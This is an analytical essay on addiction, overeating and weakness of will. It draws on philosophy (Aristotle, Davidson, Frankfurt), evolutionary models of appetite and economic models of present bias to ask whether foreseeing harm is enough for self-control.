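# Evolved appetites and failures of self-control: what addiction and overeating show about foresight and self-modification

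## The argument from addiction and overeating

A smoker believes the warnings on the packet and has sincerely told her family that she wants to stop. After dinner she lights a cigarette anyway, expecting to be annoyed with herself by bedtime.

People have puzzled over cases like hers since antiquity. Philosophers discuss them as weakness of will, which is action against one's own better judgement. Economists, psychologists and doctors study them as problems of self-control, which means acting on one's considered judgement when a present desire opposes it. Foresight is a different thing: a correct expectation of what an action will lead to, including what one will later want and do. The smoker seems to have a good deal of foresight and not much self-control, and a general argument starts from people like her:

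1. Evolution gave people appetites that suited conditions of scarcity.
2. Conditions have changed, and for many people rich food and drugs are now cheap and close at hand.
3. People know that overeating and drug use harm them.
4. Many of them carry on anyway.
5. So knowing about a harm is not enough to control the appetite that leads to it.
6. So an agent that can foresee the effects of changing itself may still change itself badly.

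Line 5 is a modest claim, since one clear case is enough to establish it and it can be true even if knowledge helps a great deal. Line 6 is much broader. It extends the conclusion from people to agents in general, and from resisting an appetite to self-modification, which is an agent's change to its own later desires, goals or way of deciding. But much of the problem is in line 4, because "carry on anyway" can mean several things.

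### Old appetites in a new environment

Lines 1 and 2 describe an evolutionary mismatch: a trait that helped survival or reproduction in past environments but does harm in a new one. In *Addiction is Not a Brain Disease (and it Matters)*, the philosopher Neil Levy (2013) describes this mismatch for food. Calories were scarce and nobody could store them for long, so people benefited from eating as much sweet and fatty food as possible whenever they found it. Restraint would have been a handicap, and people evolved no special mechanism for it. They now have to rely on general-purpose self-control, which Levy thinks is easy to circumvent or exhaust.

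Drugs fit less neatly. Levy sees no evidence that people have an innate disposition to seek them, although he notes that others disagree. Records of opium use go back nearly 6,000 years and brewing is older still, yet he thinks it unlikely that anyone had enough of either, for long enough, to get into serious trouble before farming and settled life. So line 1 is true of sugar in a way that it isn't true of heroin. For drugs the premise has to say something weaker, that people acquire the taste and have no evolved restraint to set against it. Levy's reply is that an acquired disposition need not be weaker than an innate one, and that drugs do their damage faster. That seems right, though it means the evolutionary story does less of the work for addiction than for overeating. (Why selection would leave appetites that knowledge cannot switch off is a matter for evolutionary models.)

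The evolutionary premise also makes it easy to confuse defeating an appetite's evolved function with failing at self-control. The Astral Codex Ten post *Willpower, Human and Machine* has an example of each. Sex was once a reliable proxy for reproduction, and a person on the Pill can know this without coming to want more children. She has defeated the drive's "purpose", if evolution can be said to have purposes, but she has got what she wanted. Someone who binges on Doritos while trying not to binge has done something their own considered preferences condemn. Only the binge bears on self-control, while contraception shows that learning where a desire came from need not change it. Plenty of overeating is like contraception in this respect. Someone who likes rich food, knows what it does and accepts the consequences has departed from the appetite's evolved function without breaking any resolution.

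### What the two conditions are

The American Society of Addiction Medicine's *Definition of Addiction* (2021) describes addiction as a chronic but treatable disease in which substance use or other behaviours "become compulsive and often continue despite harmful consequences". The word "compulsive" suggests that the person cannot stop. If continuing despite harm is also part of what "addiction" means, then line 4 is partly true by definition, and any discoveries have to be about what addicted people know, predict and want. A working definition can leave open whether the person can stop by defining addiction as drug use, or another behaviour, that a person finds extraordinarily hard to cut down and that continues despite serious harm.

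Addiction is also a narrower condition than people tend to assume. In *Responsibility for addiction*, the philosopher Federico Burdman points out that, according to the American diagnostic manual, the DSM, "addiction" usually refers only to the severe range of substance use disorder. He cites estimates published in 2020 that 26.5 million people in the United States met the criteria for a substance use disorder and 4.6 million for a severe one. Counting only the severe cases reduces the "many" in line 4 by more than four-fifths.

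The World Health Organization's *Childhood overweight and obesity* (2026) defines overweight and obesity as an abnormal or excessive accumulation of fat that endangers health. For adults, WHO's *Obesity and overweight* (2025) defines obesity as a body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) of 30 or more. A person 1.75 metres tall reaches that at about 92 kilograms. By this measure, about 890 million adults, 16% of the world's total, had obesity in 2022, and the rate had more than doubled since 1990.

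A body mass index of 31 does not by itself show a failure of will. The index is calculated from height and weight, not from a person's choices. WHO lists genetics, neurobiology, access to healthy food and market forces among the causes of obesity, along with eating behaviour, and in some patients a medicine or a single-gene disorder accounts for most of the weight. One can accept this without sharing WHO's political view that obesity is a "societal rather than an individual responsibility". A person with an index of 31 may never have tried to eat less, while a thin person may binge every weekend and hate it. Evidence about self-control has to come from comparing what people do with what they judged they should do or planned to do.

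### Acting against one's own judgement

Socrates, as Plato portrays him, denied that the scene on the balcony can happen as described. He said that nobody who believes a better course is open to him will continue on his present one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008, revised 2025) attributes a modern form of this denial to the moral philosopher R. M. Hare. For Hare, sincerely judging that one ought to stop involves commanding oneself to stop, and accepting such a command means obeying it if one can. On his view, either the smoker is psychologically unable to put the cigarette down, or she doesn't really judge that she ought to and is repeating what respectable people would say.

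Both types surely exist. J. L. Austin gave a counterexample from his own experience at a college dinner, where he took two segments of an ice-cream bombe that had been divided into one per person. He did not rave or snatch. "We often succumb to temptation with calm and even with finesse," he wrote, and he does not seem to be describing an irresistible urge.

Aristotle, in Book 7 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, also thought that Socrates' view conflicts with experience, but he kept part of it. He distinguished having knowledge from using it. Someone in the grip of appetite has knowledge only as a sleeping or drunken man does, and can recite the right sentences as an actor recites lines. If so, line 3 is only half true of the smoker at the moment he gives in. Aristotle divided people who give in into two kinds. The hasty don't deliberate, and he says that people who see an impulse coming and rouse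 themselves beforehand can resist it. The weak deliberate and reach a decision, but abandon it because of passion. He thought the weak were harder to cure, and he compared the person without self-control to a state that passes excellent laws and never carries them out. Foresight should therefore enable the hasty to resist but help the weak much less, which is close to line 5.

The standard modern definition is Donald Davidson's, from 1970. An agent acts incontinently in doing *b* if and only if:

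- the agent does *b* intentionally;
- the agent believes that an alternative action *a* is open to him;
- the agent judges that, all things considered, it would be better to do *a* than *b*.

Davidson was certain that such actions occur, but he saw that two attractive principles seem to rule them out. The first is that if a person judges *a* better than *b*, he wants to do *a* more. The second is that if he wants to do *a* more, and believes himself free to do either, he will do *a* if he intentionally does either. Together, they imply that nobody intentionally does what he judges worse. Davidson's solution is to treat a judgement that *a* is better "all things considered" as conditional, meaning that *a* is better given all these reasons. The principles apply to the unconditional judgement that *a* is better, and a person can make the conditional judgement without making the unconditional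 one. The smoker has added up her reasons correctly but has not drawn the unconditional conclusion. This answers the charge that weakness of will is incoherent, though it is open to question whether it describes what happens in her or only shows that her action is logically possible.

People can also be weak by breaking a resolution, an intention formed in order to stick to it when temptation comes. *What in the world is weakness of will?* discusses the philosopher Richard Holton's proposal that the ordinary notion of weakness of will involves this failure. Suppose a smoker sincerely admits that it would be best to stop but makes no plan to quit. She acts against her judgement when she smokes, but on Holton's account she has broken no resolution. Another smoker resolves to quit, throws away her cigarettes on Sunday and buys more on Tuesday. A remedy that helps one of them may be useless to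 the other.

### Willing and unwilling addicts

An act can go against a person's judgement, but Harry Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, offered another standard that an act can fail, based only on desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do or not do something. A second-order desire is a desire to have or lack a first-order desire. Frankfurt's example is a physician who treats addicts and wants to crave the drug so that he can understand what craving feels like. He doesn't want to take it, and he may prudently make sure that he couldn't even if the craving came. Someone has what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition when she wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act.

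He then imagines three addicts who have the same physiological condition and take the drug whatever happens, so their drug use alone does not distinguish them. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and tries everything he can think of to resist it, but always fails. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he has a second-order volition that the desire to refrain should win. The wanton addict may have the same conflicting desires but does not care which one wins. The willing addict is delighted with his condition and would take steps to renew his craving if it began to fade.

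Frankfurt's unwilling addict differs from Davidson's agent, though the two are easy to confuse. Frankfurt stipulates that the addict's desire is too strong to withstand, while Davidson's agent believes that he could do otherwise. The unwilling addict also disowns his craving. Greenspan spells out that, on this account, an unfree smoker who is not a wanton would see her addicted desires as external to herself. This description need not fit the woman on the balcony, who may enjoy cigarettes, regard the enjoyment as entirely hers and still think she would be better off without it.

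### What "carry on anyway" could mean

Line 4 could mean that people *cannot* override the appetite. Alcoholics Anonymous makes this kind of claim in the first of its twelve steps, in which members admit that they are "powerless over alcohol", though IAI's *Are Addicts Truly Powerless?* asks whether to take it literally. One can test the claim by varying the incentives. If a drinker abstains for a modest reward, or whenever his employer is in the room, then "cannot" was too strong, at least on those occasions. Burdman reports that most people who have drug problems at some point reach stable remission without any treatment, many of them around the age of 35. This is evidence against a general inability, but some people try for years and never manage to quit, and quitting at 35 does not prove that one could have quit at 25. Laboratory studies of choices between drugs and alternatives bear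 directly on this question, and on the dispute over whether addiction is a disease or a choice.

Perhaps addicts do not, on balance, want to stop, whatever they tell their families. Philosophy Now's *Addicts Mythmakers and Philosophers* describes this as the willingness model, commonly called the moral model. Addicts' own statements are weak evidence against it, given Hare's point about lip service. Regret is only somewhat better evidence, since people can regret the consequences of a choice and still make it again. Frankfurt's willing addict would refuse even a free cure, so a stronger test is whether a smoker, when calm, will give up something she values to lose the option of smoking or the craving itself.

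An intermediate claim is that people often *do not* override the appetite, although they could and judge that they should. Austin's ice cream example illustrates this. Unlike its two rivals, this claim predicts that the same person will both change their behaviour when the stakes change and seek out restraints on it.

The argument needs this middle reading. If people do not on balance want to stop, their self-control has not failed and line 5 has no support. If they cannot stop, line 5 is true for the trivial reason that knowledge does not help someone who cannot act on it, and it has little bearing on an agent that can alter the appetite itself.

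### From foresight to control

Even if the middle reading holds for many people, a smoker still needs to complete four steps to quit. She has to know the harm smoking does and predict that she will want a cigarette after dinner tomorrow and light one. Then she has to choose a remedy, such as keeping no cigarettes in the flat or asking her doctor for a medicine, and carry it out. Foresight covers the first two steps. Failure at any of the four can keep her smoking, so a study that records only whether she smokes cannot show which step failed.

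People's predictions of their own behaviour are less reliable than is usually assumed. Burdman imagines someone who accepts that drugs are addictive but tells himself that he will just quit if his use ever becomes a problem. He knows the harm but mispredicts his own behaviour. Burdman draws on the economist George Loewenstein, who argued that people underestimate how much hunger, pain and other bodily states will change what they want. Some women, including some who have given birth before, decide against anaesthesia for childbirth and then demand it during labour. If the smoker's confidence on Sunday is a similar mistake, she never had full foresight, so her case does not show that foresight is insufficient.

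This is a problem for line 6. Taking up a drug is a kind of self-modification, since a series of choices leaves the person with a new and stubborn desire. But as Burdman says, hardly anyone makes those choices in full awareness of where they will lead, so the failure is largely one of foresight. An established smoker may foresee everything, but she is failing to resist a desire, which is different from redesigning one. Frankfurt's physician only wishes for a new desire, and he may prudently put the drug out of his own reach in case the wish comes true. The willing addict would act to keep the craving he already has, which resembles the goal preservation studied in formal work on self-modifying agents. The Astral Codex Ten post extends the Doritos case to machines by suggesting that training might give an AI system something like reflexes first and a planning faculty later, and that the reflexes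 might sometimes override the planning. That would be weakness of will rather than a bad choice about what to become.

A direct instance of line 6 would be someone who correctly foresees how a change will affect her later desires, judges the change bad, and makes it anyway. The closest case is the ex-smoker who accepts one cigarette at a party, quite sure that it will bring the habit back.

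## Why evolution would build appetites that knowledge does not switch off

The ex-smoker at the party has all the information she needs, but it doesn't reduce her craving. Much less dangerous tastes can be just as hard to change. The psychologist Martin Seligman once ate filet mignon with béarnaise sauce and fell ill about six hours later. He then learned that a colleague had the flu and that his wife, who had eaten the same sauce, was fine. He knew the sauce wasn't to blame, but years later he still couldn't bear it. Smith and Tasnádi (2005), in *A Theory of Natural Addiction*, tell this story alongside John Garcia's experiments of the 1960s. Garcia's rats readily learned to link a flavour with nausea, or a noise and a light with an electric shock, but they did not learn when he swapped the pairings.

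Several evolutionary models explain why selection might not produce an animal that revises its tastes whenever it learns better, even though such an animal would seem to have an advantage. These models give a reason to expect that a person can know about a harm and still have the same appetite, though they don't test any of the four steps from knowing about a harm to carrying out a remedy.

### Tastes as a substitute for knowledge

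Natural selection favors traits that lead to more descendants, so it is a little odd that people want anything else. A creature could want only descendants, and eat because it understood that it had to eat to have them. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, show that this would be the best design for a creature that fully understood its world, but that a creature with faulty beliefs does better if it also likes food for its own sake.

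Their model has a single choice. An animal can accept an option, such as eating some food it has found, or reject it. If it accepts, it succeeds (say, by living long enough to reproduce) with probability *p*. If it rejects, it succeeds with probability *q*. It sees only a noisy signal of each probability, and it has one fixed rule for turning signals into estimates. Its utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes that represents what it prefers, assigns 1 to success, 0 to failure and an extra amount *y* to the act of eating, whatever happens afterwards. The animal therefore eats whenever

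*y* + (its estimate of *p*) > (its estimate of *q*).

If *y* is zero, the animal eats only as a means to survival. A positive *y* is a taste for food. Selection favours the value of *y* that produces the most successes, and Samuelson and Swinkels prove that this value satisfies

E[*p* − *q* | estimated difference = −*y*] = 0.

The animal should be undecided in exactly those cases where a perfect reasoner with the same signals would be undecided. The best *y* is zero if the animal already reads its signals correctly when the choice is close, and positive if it undervalues eating in those cases, by enough to make up the shortfall. The average error doesn't matter. In one of the paper's examples, the animal overrates food on average but still benefits from a taste for it, because it underrates food when the decision is close.

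In the same example, the best taste gets stronger as the animal's beliefs become less informative. Samuelson and Swinkels point to blinking, which is partly under conscious control, but which nobody can stop for more than a few seconds. Our ancestors presumably had few reliable reasons to do so.

Fear may resist information for a similar reason. Suppose a swamp with poisonous snakes kills one visitor in 1,000 and gives the rest no warning, while a poisonous mushroom kills two eaters in 1,000 and makes the others sick. The mushroom is more dangerous, but most people who wrongly think it is safe get sick and stop eating it, while someone who makes the same mistake about the swamp keeps crossing it until a snake bites him. A fear of the swamp that persists after someone says it is safe would therefore be more useful than an equally persistent fear of the mushroom. Famine seems more like the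 swamp, because a person who wrongly concludes that food will always be plentiful may get no warning until it runs out.

Samuelson and Swinkels argue that tastes would generally remain useful even if selection had improved beliefs as far as it could, as long as the animal has to apply one rule to signals of different reliability. They also think that tastes are much easier to evolve. Some animals like carrots slightly more than others do, and selection can keep the ones that fare best, however complicated the reason. Building in an understanding of vitamin A would take far more. Individuals can't make up for this themselves, because nobody has time to learn by trial and error which nutrients lead to healthy births. Samuelson and Swinkels credit the economist Arthur Robson with a related argument from 2001, that an animal that judged its foods only by its number of descendants would have too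 small a sample to learn from.

The most doubtful assumption is that a creature forms its beliefs by a single rule. Samuelson and Swinkels concede that this is literally false, and claim only that any creature's way of forming beliefs is coarse compared with the variety of situations it meets. That seems plausible for most animals, but less so for people, who can learn what is in a particular food by reading its nutrition label.

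### The same taste in two environments

Changing one number in their second example makes it illustrate evolutionary mismatch. In the original, *p* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the animal sees it exactly. Going without food always succeeds one time in three, but the animal's information about this is worthless, so its estimate of *q* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best taste is *y* = 1/3.

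If a meal has *p* = 0.4 and the animal happens to estimate *q* at 0.6 that day, it declines the meal without a taste for food. This is a mistake, since 0.4 is more than one-third. With the taste, it eats, because 0.4 + 0.33 exceeds 0.6. The taste also sometimes makes the animal eat when it shouldn't, such as when *p* is only 0.2, but it helps overall.

Now suppose food becomes plentiful and going without succeeds two times in three, while the taste stays the same. The success rates below are illustrative and were calculated from this set-up, not taken from the paper.

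| The animal | Old environment (*q* = 1/3) | New environment (*q* = 2/3) |
|---|---|---|
| Poor information, no taste for food | 50.0% | 66.7% |
| Poor information, taste of 1/3 | 52.5% | 59.9% |
| Full information, no taste for food | 55.6% | 72.2% |
| Full information, taste of 1/3 | 50.0% | 66.7% |

For the poorly informed animal, the taste raises its chances by 2.5 percentage points in the old environment and lowers them by almost 7 in the new one. The bottom right-hand cell is the closest to a well-informed person in a rich country. Because she knows both probabilities, she does better than the poorly informed animal with the same taste. But she eats whenever *p* is above one-third, although eating lowers her chances whenever *p* is below two-thirds. So on a third of occasions she eats knowing that this will lower her chances.

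On another third of occasions, when *p* is below one-third, she turns the food down. The taste biases her decision, but a large enough known harm outweighs it. A model like this can explain why a drive might persist even when people know it does harm. It gives no reason to think that people *cannot* override the drive, and we can't use it to work out how strong any real appetite is.

It also doesn't yet describe a failure by her own standards, because she isn't acting against her considered preferences. Those preferences include the pleasure of eating, and she gets what she most prefers. She is like someone who enjoys rich food, knows its effects and accepts them.

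### Why food in view is harder to refuse

Samuelson and Swinkels model inner conflict by letting the animal's utility depend on the options it can see and doesn't take. They imagine a hunter who knows a good deal about the dangers of a particular hunt, but whose beliefs about whether he can safely skip a meal are unreliable. A strong taste for steak would send him on hunts he rightly thinks too dangerous, while a weak taste would make him too quick to pass up a steak already in front of him. He does better with a modest liking for steak plus a penalty for leaving a visible steak uneaten. In one of their numerical examples, eating adds an extra 1/8 to his utility and leaving visible food uneaten subtracts 1/4. The total push towards eating is then 3/8 when the food is at hand and only 1/8 when it isn't.

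This fits the common experience that cashews are harder to resist on the coffee table than in the pantry. For someone with these preferences, the best outcome is to have no cashews in sight, the next best is to eat them, and the worst is to look at them without eating any. She may avoid a steakhouse even if she is certain she would order the salad, because sitting near the steak would be unpleasant. If that is right, putting food out of sight should help people who would not benefit from more information about saturated fat.

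Samuelson and Swinkels insist that this conflict is not just a product of mismatch. It would have existed in the environment where the preferences evolved, because it made people's choices better on the whole. The argument from addiction and overeating starts with an appetite suited to scarcity and a change in conditions. On this account, people would have struggled with temptation before conditions changed, although cheap food makes giving in more costly. (Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that present bias, the extra weight people put on whatever is immediate, may have a similar origin.)

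The paper's weak point is that it supports its picture of temptation mainly with introspection and everyday examples. Proving that a design would have been useful does not establish that it evolved. The predictions also depend on fine details. The push on behaviour is usually weaker where the animal has better information, but Samuelson and Swinkels construct a case where it is stronger.

### Addiction as a habit learned from a false cue

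The tastes discussed so far are fixed, but addiction grows with use. Economists had already modelled addictive goods as goods that people want more tomorrow if they consume them today. Smith and Tasnádi ask when a forager would benefit from having tastes that work this way.

Their forager chooses amounts *x* and *a* of two foods, which have to fit into a gut of limited size. It needs at least *k* units of some micronutrient and dies if it gets less. The concentrations of the nutrient, *C*ₓ and *C*ₐ, are random and independent, so the best it can do is to maximise

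P(*C*ₓ*x* + *C*ₐ*a* ≥ *k*).

Sometimes the second food has a cue, such as sweetness, that it is likely to be more nutritious. Sweetness was a good cue in nature because only ripe fruit and raw honey had high concentrations of sugar. Smith and Tasnádi prove, for a simple family of probability distributions, that the forager should eat more of the second food when the cue is present. For example, if the cue raises that food's average nutrient concentration from a half to two-thirds of the maximum, the share of the gut that the forager should fill with it also rises from a half to two-thirds.

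In the next version of the model, the forager must choose its diet before it knows whether the cue will appear. Each time it tastes sweetness, it raises its estimate of how often this food is sweet, which makes the food more attractive in the next period. This forms a habit, which in the old environment is simply successful learning.

Refined sugar breaks the link between sweetness and nutrients. In the last step of the model, sweetness appears every time and carries no information, but the forager keeps choosing as though it did. It eats more and more of the sweet food while its true chance of survival falls, which is how Smith and Tasnádi define a harmful addiction. This result depends on the forager learning how often sweet food turns up but never whether sweetness still means nourishment. A forager that could learn that sweetness no longer means nourishment would eventually lose the habit.

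Most people can say that sweets contain no vitamins, but Smith and Tasnádi argue that the "belief" in their model need not be conscious or open to conscious control. They locate it partly in the body's own opioids, which resemble morphine. Sweet food releases one of these chemicals in rats' brains, and morphine makes rats eat more in the short term. In people, drugs that block opioids make tasty food less pleasant without reducing reported hunger. These findings suggest that sweetness is rewarding in itself, before any reasoning about nutrition begins. However, most studies have found that the blocking drugs have little long-term effect on eating or body weight, so opioids can't fully explain overeating.

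### Drugs as false signals, and the problem of plant poisons

Sugar reaches the brain by way of the tongue, whereas injected heroin activates opioid receptors with no food involved. Nesse and Berridge (1997), in *Psychoactive drug use in evolutionary perspective*, argue that pure drugs and direct routes of taking them are evolutionarily new and bypass the systems that would normally process information about what is good for the body. A drug that produces pleasant feelings gives a false signal that something beneficial has happened. Yong, Lim and colleagues describe a similar mistake in male jewel beetles, which try to mate with beer bottles because the bottles exaggerate the colour and gloss of a female.

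Nesse and Berridge distinguish "liking" a drug from "wanting" it, and say that people can keep using drugs that no longer give them pleasure. If so, a user may know that the next dose will disappoint her and want it just as much. This gap may not be limited to drugs. Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utility*, start from psychologists' reports that people routinely choose as though outcomes will be better than they turn out to be. They argue that selection could favour such errors in prediction, because an agent that anticipated how its own satisfactions would adjust might make worse choices over time.

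*Revealing the paradox of drug reward in human evolution* (Sullivan, Hagen and Hammerstein, 2008) raises a serious objection to the false-signal account. Nicotine, morphine and cocaine are plant poisons, which evolved because they deterred animals from eating the plants. When researchers altered tobacco plants to make less nicotine, the plants lost three times as much leaf area to herbivores. It is strange that substances that evolved to deter animals should reward people, and even stranger if people's ancestors encountered them regularly. *Psychotropic substance-seeking* (Sullivan and Hagen, 2002) claims that this exposure goes back millions of years.

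The main evidence that our ancestors consumed plant drugs comes from liver enzymes. Humans and other animals have a large family of enzymes, the cytochrome P450s, some of which break down plant toxins. If people had stopped consuming these toxins, random mutation should have degraded the genes for these enzymes, and for the most part it hasn't. One study of 11 of the genes in 93 people found that genetic differences that alter the enzyme were only 0.27 times as common as those that don't, a sign that selection has been removing harmful changes. People in Ethiopia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey also often carry extra working copies of a gene whose enzyme breaks down opiates and amphetamine-like compounds. The opium poppy is native to the region around Turkey, and people in Ethiopia and Arabia chew khat, a plant with amphetamine-like effects. This geographic correlation is suggestive at best, but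 together the findings make it hard to believe that our ancestors lived without drugs.

The objection from Sullivan and colleagues does less damage to what Nesse and Berridge claim. A liver that can handle the nicotine in an occasional mouthful of leaves is not necessarily prepared for 20 cigarettes a day, and Smith and Tasnádi remark that nobody thinks hypodermic needles have been around long enough for people to evolve an innate aversion to heroin. Enzymes that clear a poison from the blood are also weak evidence about whether the brain has defences against its appeal. And Sullivan and colleagues are trying to explain why people start taking drugs, which many beginners find unpleasant, and explicitly set dependence aside. Their objection therefore undermines a simple account of first use, but the craving of an established smoker needs a different explanation. They offer no firm resolution,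 but raise the possibility that humans evolved to exploit the poisons for their own benefit.

### Thrifty genes, drifting genes and energy spent

Appetite only partly explains obesity, because bodies also differ in how readily they store what people eat. In 1962 the geneticist James Neel proposed that genes which predispose people to diabetes had once been "thrifty", helping their carriers make the most of food when it was available, which was an advantage as long as famines followed times of plenty. Braithwaite and Schwartz (2022), in *Misalignment of Reward Response With Healthful Behavior*, more or less take the survival of thrifty genes for granted. They add that heart attacks, strokes and other consequences of excess weight come disproportionately after reproductive age, when selection has much less effect.

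The biologist John Speakman has argued since 2007 that the thrifty-gene hypothesis is wrong. Severe famines became common only after the arrival of farming, he says, and they killed mainly small children and old people, often through disease, so being fat would have made little difference. If thrifty genes had given a large advantage for two million years, nearly everyone should now carry them and become obese when food is plentiful, but many people don't become obese. Speakman suggests that predators once kept weight down, because fat animals are easier to catch. In his account, predators no longer had this effect once early humans had fire, weapons and the habit of acting together. The genes that set an upper limit on weight then changed at random, through genetic drift, which left some people with a much higher limit than others.

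Andrew Prentice and colleagues replied that famine also reduces fertility, so women with more fat could have left more children even if they were no less likely to die. This answers Speakman's point about who dies in famines, but his account still more easily explains why people in the same town vary so much in body fat. Both views could be partly right, since selection could have favoured a taste for sweet and fatty food while the upper limit on stored fat drifted. If Speakman is right, the susceptibility to obesity was never an adaptation to scarcity, and the first line of the argument from overeating applies only to the appetite.

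A rival explanation, in which appetite matters much less, is that people gained weight because they stopped moving. The anthropologist Herman Pontzer and colleagues tested one version of it in 2012 among the Hadza, who hunt and gather in northern Tanzania. The researchers used doubly labelled water, which contains rare isotopes, and calculated how much energy people burned from how quickly the isotopes left their bodies. The Hadza were more physically active than people in Western countries, but after allowing for body size they burned about the same amount of energy in a day.

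In 2025, Amanda McGrosky, Pontzer and colleagues published a much larger comparison, *Energy expenditure and obesity across the economic spectrum*, with measurements from 4,213 adults in 34 populations. People in richer populations were larger and burned more energy in total. Adjusted for body size, total expenditure was roughly 6 to 11% lower in the more developed economies, so inactivity may have played some part. But the adjusted difference accounted for only about a tenth of the extra body fat associated with economic development. The researchers concluded that diet matters far more. Their figures for intake were estimates, and comparisons between populations can't rule out other causes. In the 25 populations with suitable data, body fat was also higher where ultra-processed food made up more of the diet, but a feeding experiment is needed to show whether the food itself makes people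 eat more.

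## Models of choice in which a person foresees the harm and still consumes

An inherited taste can explain why someone still wants the cake after reading the label, but not how she decides whether to eat it or whether predicting her decision helps her. Economists have modelled this decision in three main ways, which differ in how foresight affects her. In the first, she foresees everything and has no self-control problem. In the second, she is biased towards the present, and foreseeing her own lapses can either help her or make things worse. In the third, she knows that at certain moments her judgement will not affect what she does, and she plans around those moments as best she can.

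### The addict as a consistent planner

In 1988 the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy proposed a theory of "rational addiction", in which addicts look ahead and choose what is best for them overall. The theory depends on a stock of past consumption, which grows with use and shrinks with abstinence. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2002), in *Addiction and Present-Biased Preferences*, give a simplified version in which a person either uses a drug in a given period or doesn't. Let *a* be 1 if she uses and 0 if she abstains. The stock *k* then follows the rule

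*k*ₜ = γ*k*ₜ₋₁ + *a*ₜ₋₁,

where γ is the share of the stock that survives from one period to the next. If γ is 0.9, someone who always uses approaches a stock of 10. If γ is zero, a single period of abstinence ends the habit.

A larger stock makes her worse off whatever she does, because of ill health, trouble at work and tolerance (the weakening of a drug's effect with regular use). It also makes abstaining even more unpleasant than using. In the simplest form of the model, her utility in a period is

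*x* − ρ*k* if she uses, and *y* − (ρ + σ)*k* if she abstains,

with ρ and σ both positive. The advantage of using over abstaining is therefore

(*x* − *y*) + σ*k*,

which rises with *k* even though both utilities fall. A heavy smoker may enjoy each cigarette less than a beginner does and still have more reason to light it, because going without has become so much worse.

A rational addict cares about the future. She multiplies utility by a discount factor, δ, for each period she has to wait for it. Because δ is the same for every period, her preferences don't change merely as a date gets closer. Unless she learns something new, at 40 she will still prefer the plan she made at 20.

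Suppose γ is zero, δ is 0.9, and someone with a habit gets −6 in every period she keeps using. (The drug figures here and below are illustrative and follow from O'Donoghue and Rabin's set-up, but don't come from their paper.) Using forever is worth −6/(1 − 0.9) = −60. She would quit today if quitting meant one period worth −35 and then zero for the rest of her life, but she would keep using if that one period were worth −70.

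This second smoker is unhappy and knows exactly what smoking does to her, but she has no self-control problem. She would happily accept a painless cure, unlike Frankfurt's willing addict. She keeps smoking because quitting would be so unpleasant that, on balance, she doesn't want to do it. Her case is therefore no evidence that self-control takes more than foresight.

It is harder to explain why she started. In the example, a person without a habit would need an immediate pull of at least 54 (0.9 × 60) to begin. Becker and Murphy suggested that youth, divorce or the death of a loved one might make the pull unusually strong but, as O'Donoghue and Rabin point out, did not analyse this formally. Other economists have suggested that beginners take a gamble because they don't know how addictive the drug will be for them. That seems plausible, but such a beginner doesn't fully foresee the harm.

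### Extra weight on the present

Suppose you have to do an unpleasant job that will take seven hours on 1 April or eight hours on 15 April. As O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, observe, virtually everyone asked on 1 February would choose the seven hours, but most people are apt to put the job off once 1 April arrives. A consistent planner would not reverse herself like this. A person with present bias might, because she gives extra weight to whatever is immediate. Her utility from the point of view of period *t* is

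*U*ₜ = *u*ₜ + β(δ*u*ₜ₊₁ + δ²*u*ₜ₊₂ + …),

where *u* is the utility she gets in a single period and β is a number between 0 and 1. If β is 1, she is a consistent planner. If β is 0.5, she counts everything after today at half its value, on top of the ordinary discounting. Ignoring δ, she compares half of seven hours with half of eight in February and chooses seven. On 1 April she compares seven hours now with half of eight, and puts the job off.

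Her plans now depend on what she thinks she'll do later. A naive agent believes she will stick to today's plan, while a sophisticated agent knows she will be just as biased tomorrow and correctly predicts when she will abandon it. The two have identical preferences, so any difference in what they do comes from self-prediction, the second of the four steps from knowing a harm to avoiding it.

### How accurate self-prediction can make matters worse

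O'Donoghue and Rabin's clearest example is about going to the cinema. You have a coupon for one film, which you can use on any of the next four Saturdays. The films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to you, in the order they are shown. You enjoy the film as soon as you see it, β is 0.5 and δ is 1.

Someone without present bias waits for the 13. The other two make these comparisons:

| Saturday | Film's value | Naive agent | Sophisticated agent |
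|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Expects 13 by waiting, worth 6.5 today, so waits | Expects 5 by waiting, worth 2.5 today, so goes |
| 2 | 5 | Expects 13 by waiting, worth 6.5 today, so waits | Would expect 8 by waiting, worth 4, so would go |
| 3 | 8 | Expects 13 by waiting, worth 6.5 today, so goes | Would expect 13 by waiting, worth 6.5, so would go |
| 4 | 13 | Has already gone | Would have to go |

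The sophisticated column is easier to follow from the bottom up. On the third Saturday, the sophisticated agent would give in and take the 8. On the second, knowing she would not wait for the 13, she would take the 5, because 5 now beats half of 8. On the first, she knows that waiting will only get her the 5, so she takes the 3. The naive agent wrongly believes that she will hold out for the best film, so she waits until the third Saturday and takes the 8. She does better than the sophisticated agent, who predicts her own behavior perfectly but gets only 3.

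The bias doesn't have to be large. Suppose that β is 0.9 and that a treat is worth 1 in week 1 and grows in value by 10% a week, reaching nearly 10 in week 25. By the same reasoning, the sophisticated agent takes it in week 1, because the next week's treat, discounted by a tenth, is always worth slightly less than the current one. The naive agent waits until week 24 and gets about 9.

The sophisticated filmgoer's main problem is that she can't use her prediction to make herself wait. On the first Saturday, the Depp film is worth 6.5 to her even after the bias, more than twice the value of what she takes. She would gladly give the coupon to a friend who could hold it until the fourth week. She has knowledge and self-prediction but no remedy, so she is stuck at the third of the four steps. The naive agent wouldn't give the friend her coupon, because she sees no danger in keeping it.

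When the cost is immediate and the reward comes later, it helps to predict your own choices. Suppose you have to miss one of the four Saturday films, worth 3, 5, 8 and 13, to write a report, and the benefit at work is the same whichever Saturday you choose. It would be best to miss the first film. The naive agent puts the report off because missing a 5 next week, at half weight, seems better than missing a 3 today. She reasons the same way on the next two Saturdays and ends up missing the Depp film, worth 13. The sophisticated agent also delays on the first Saturday, but she writes the report on the second, missing the film worth 5, because she knows she would otherwise put it off until the last.

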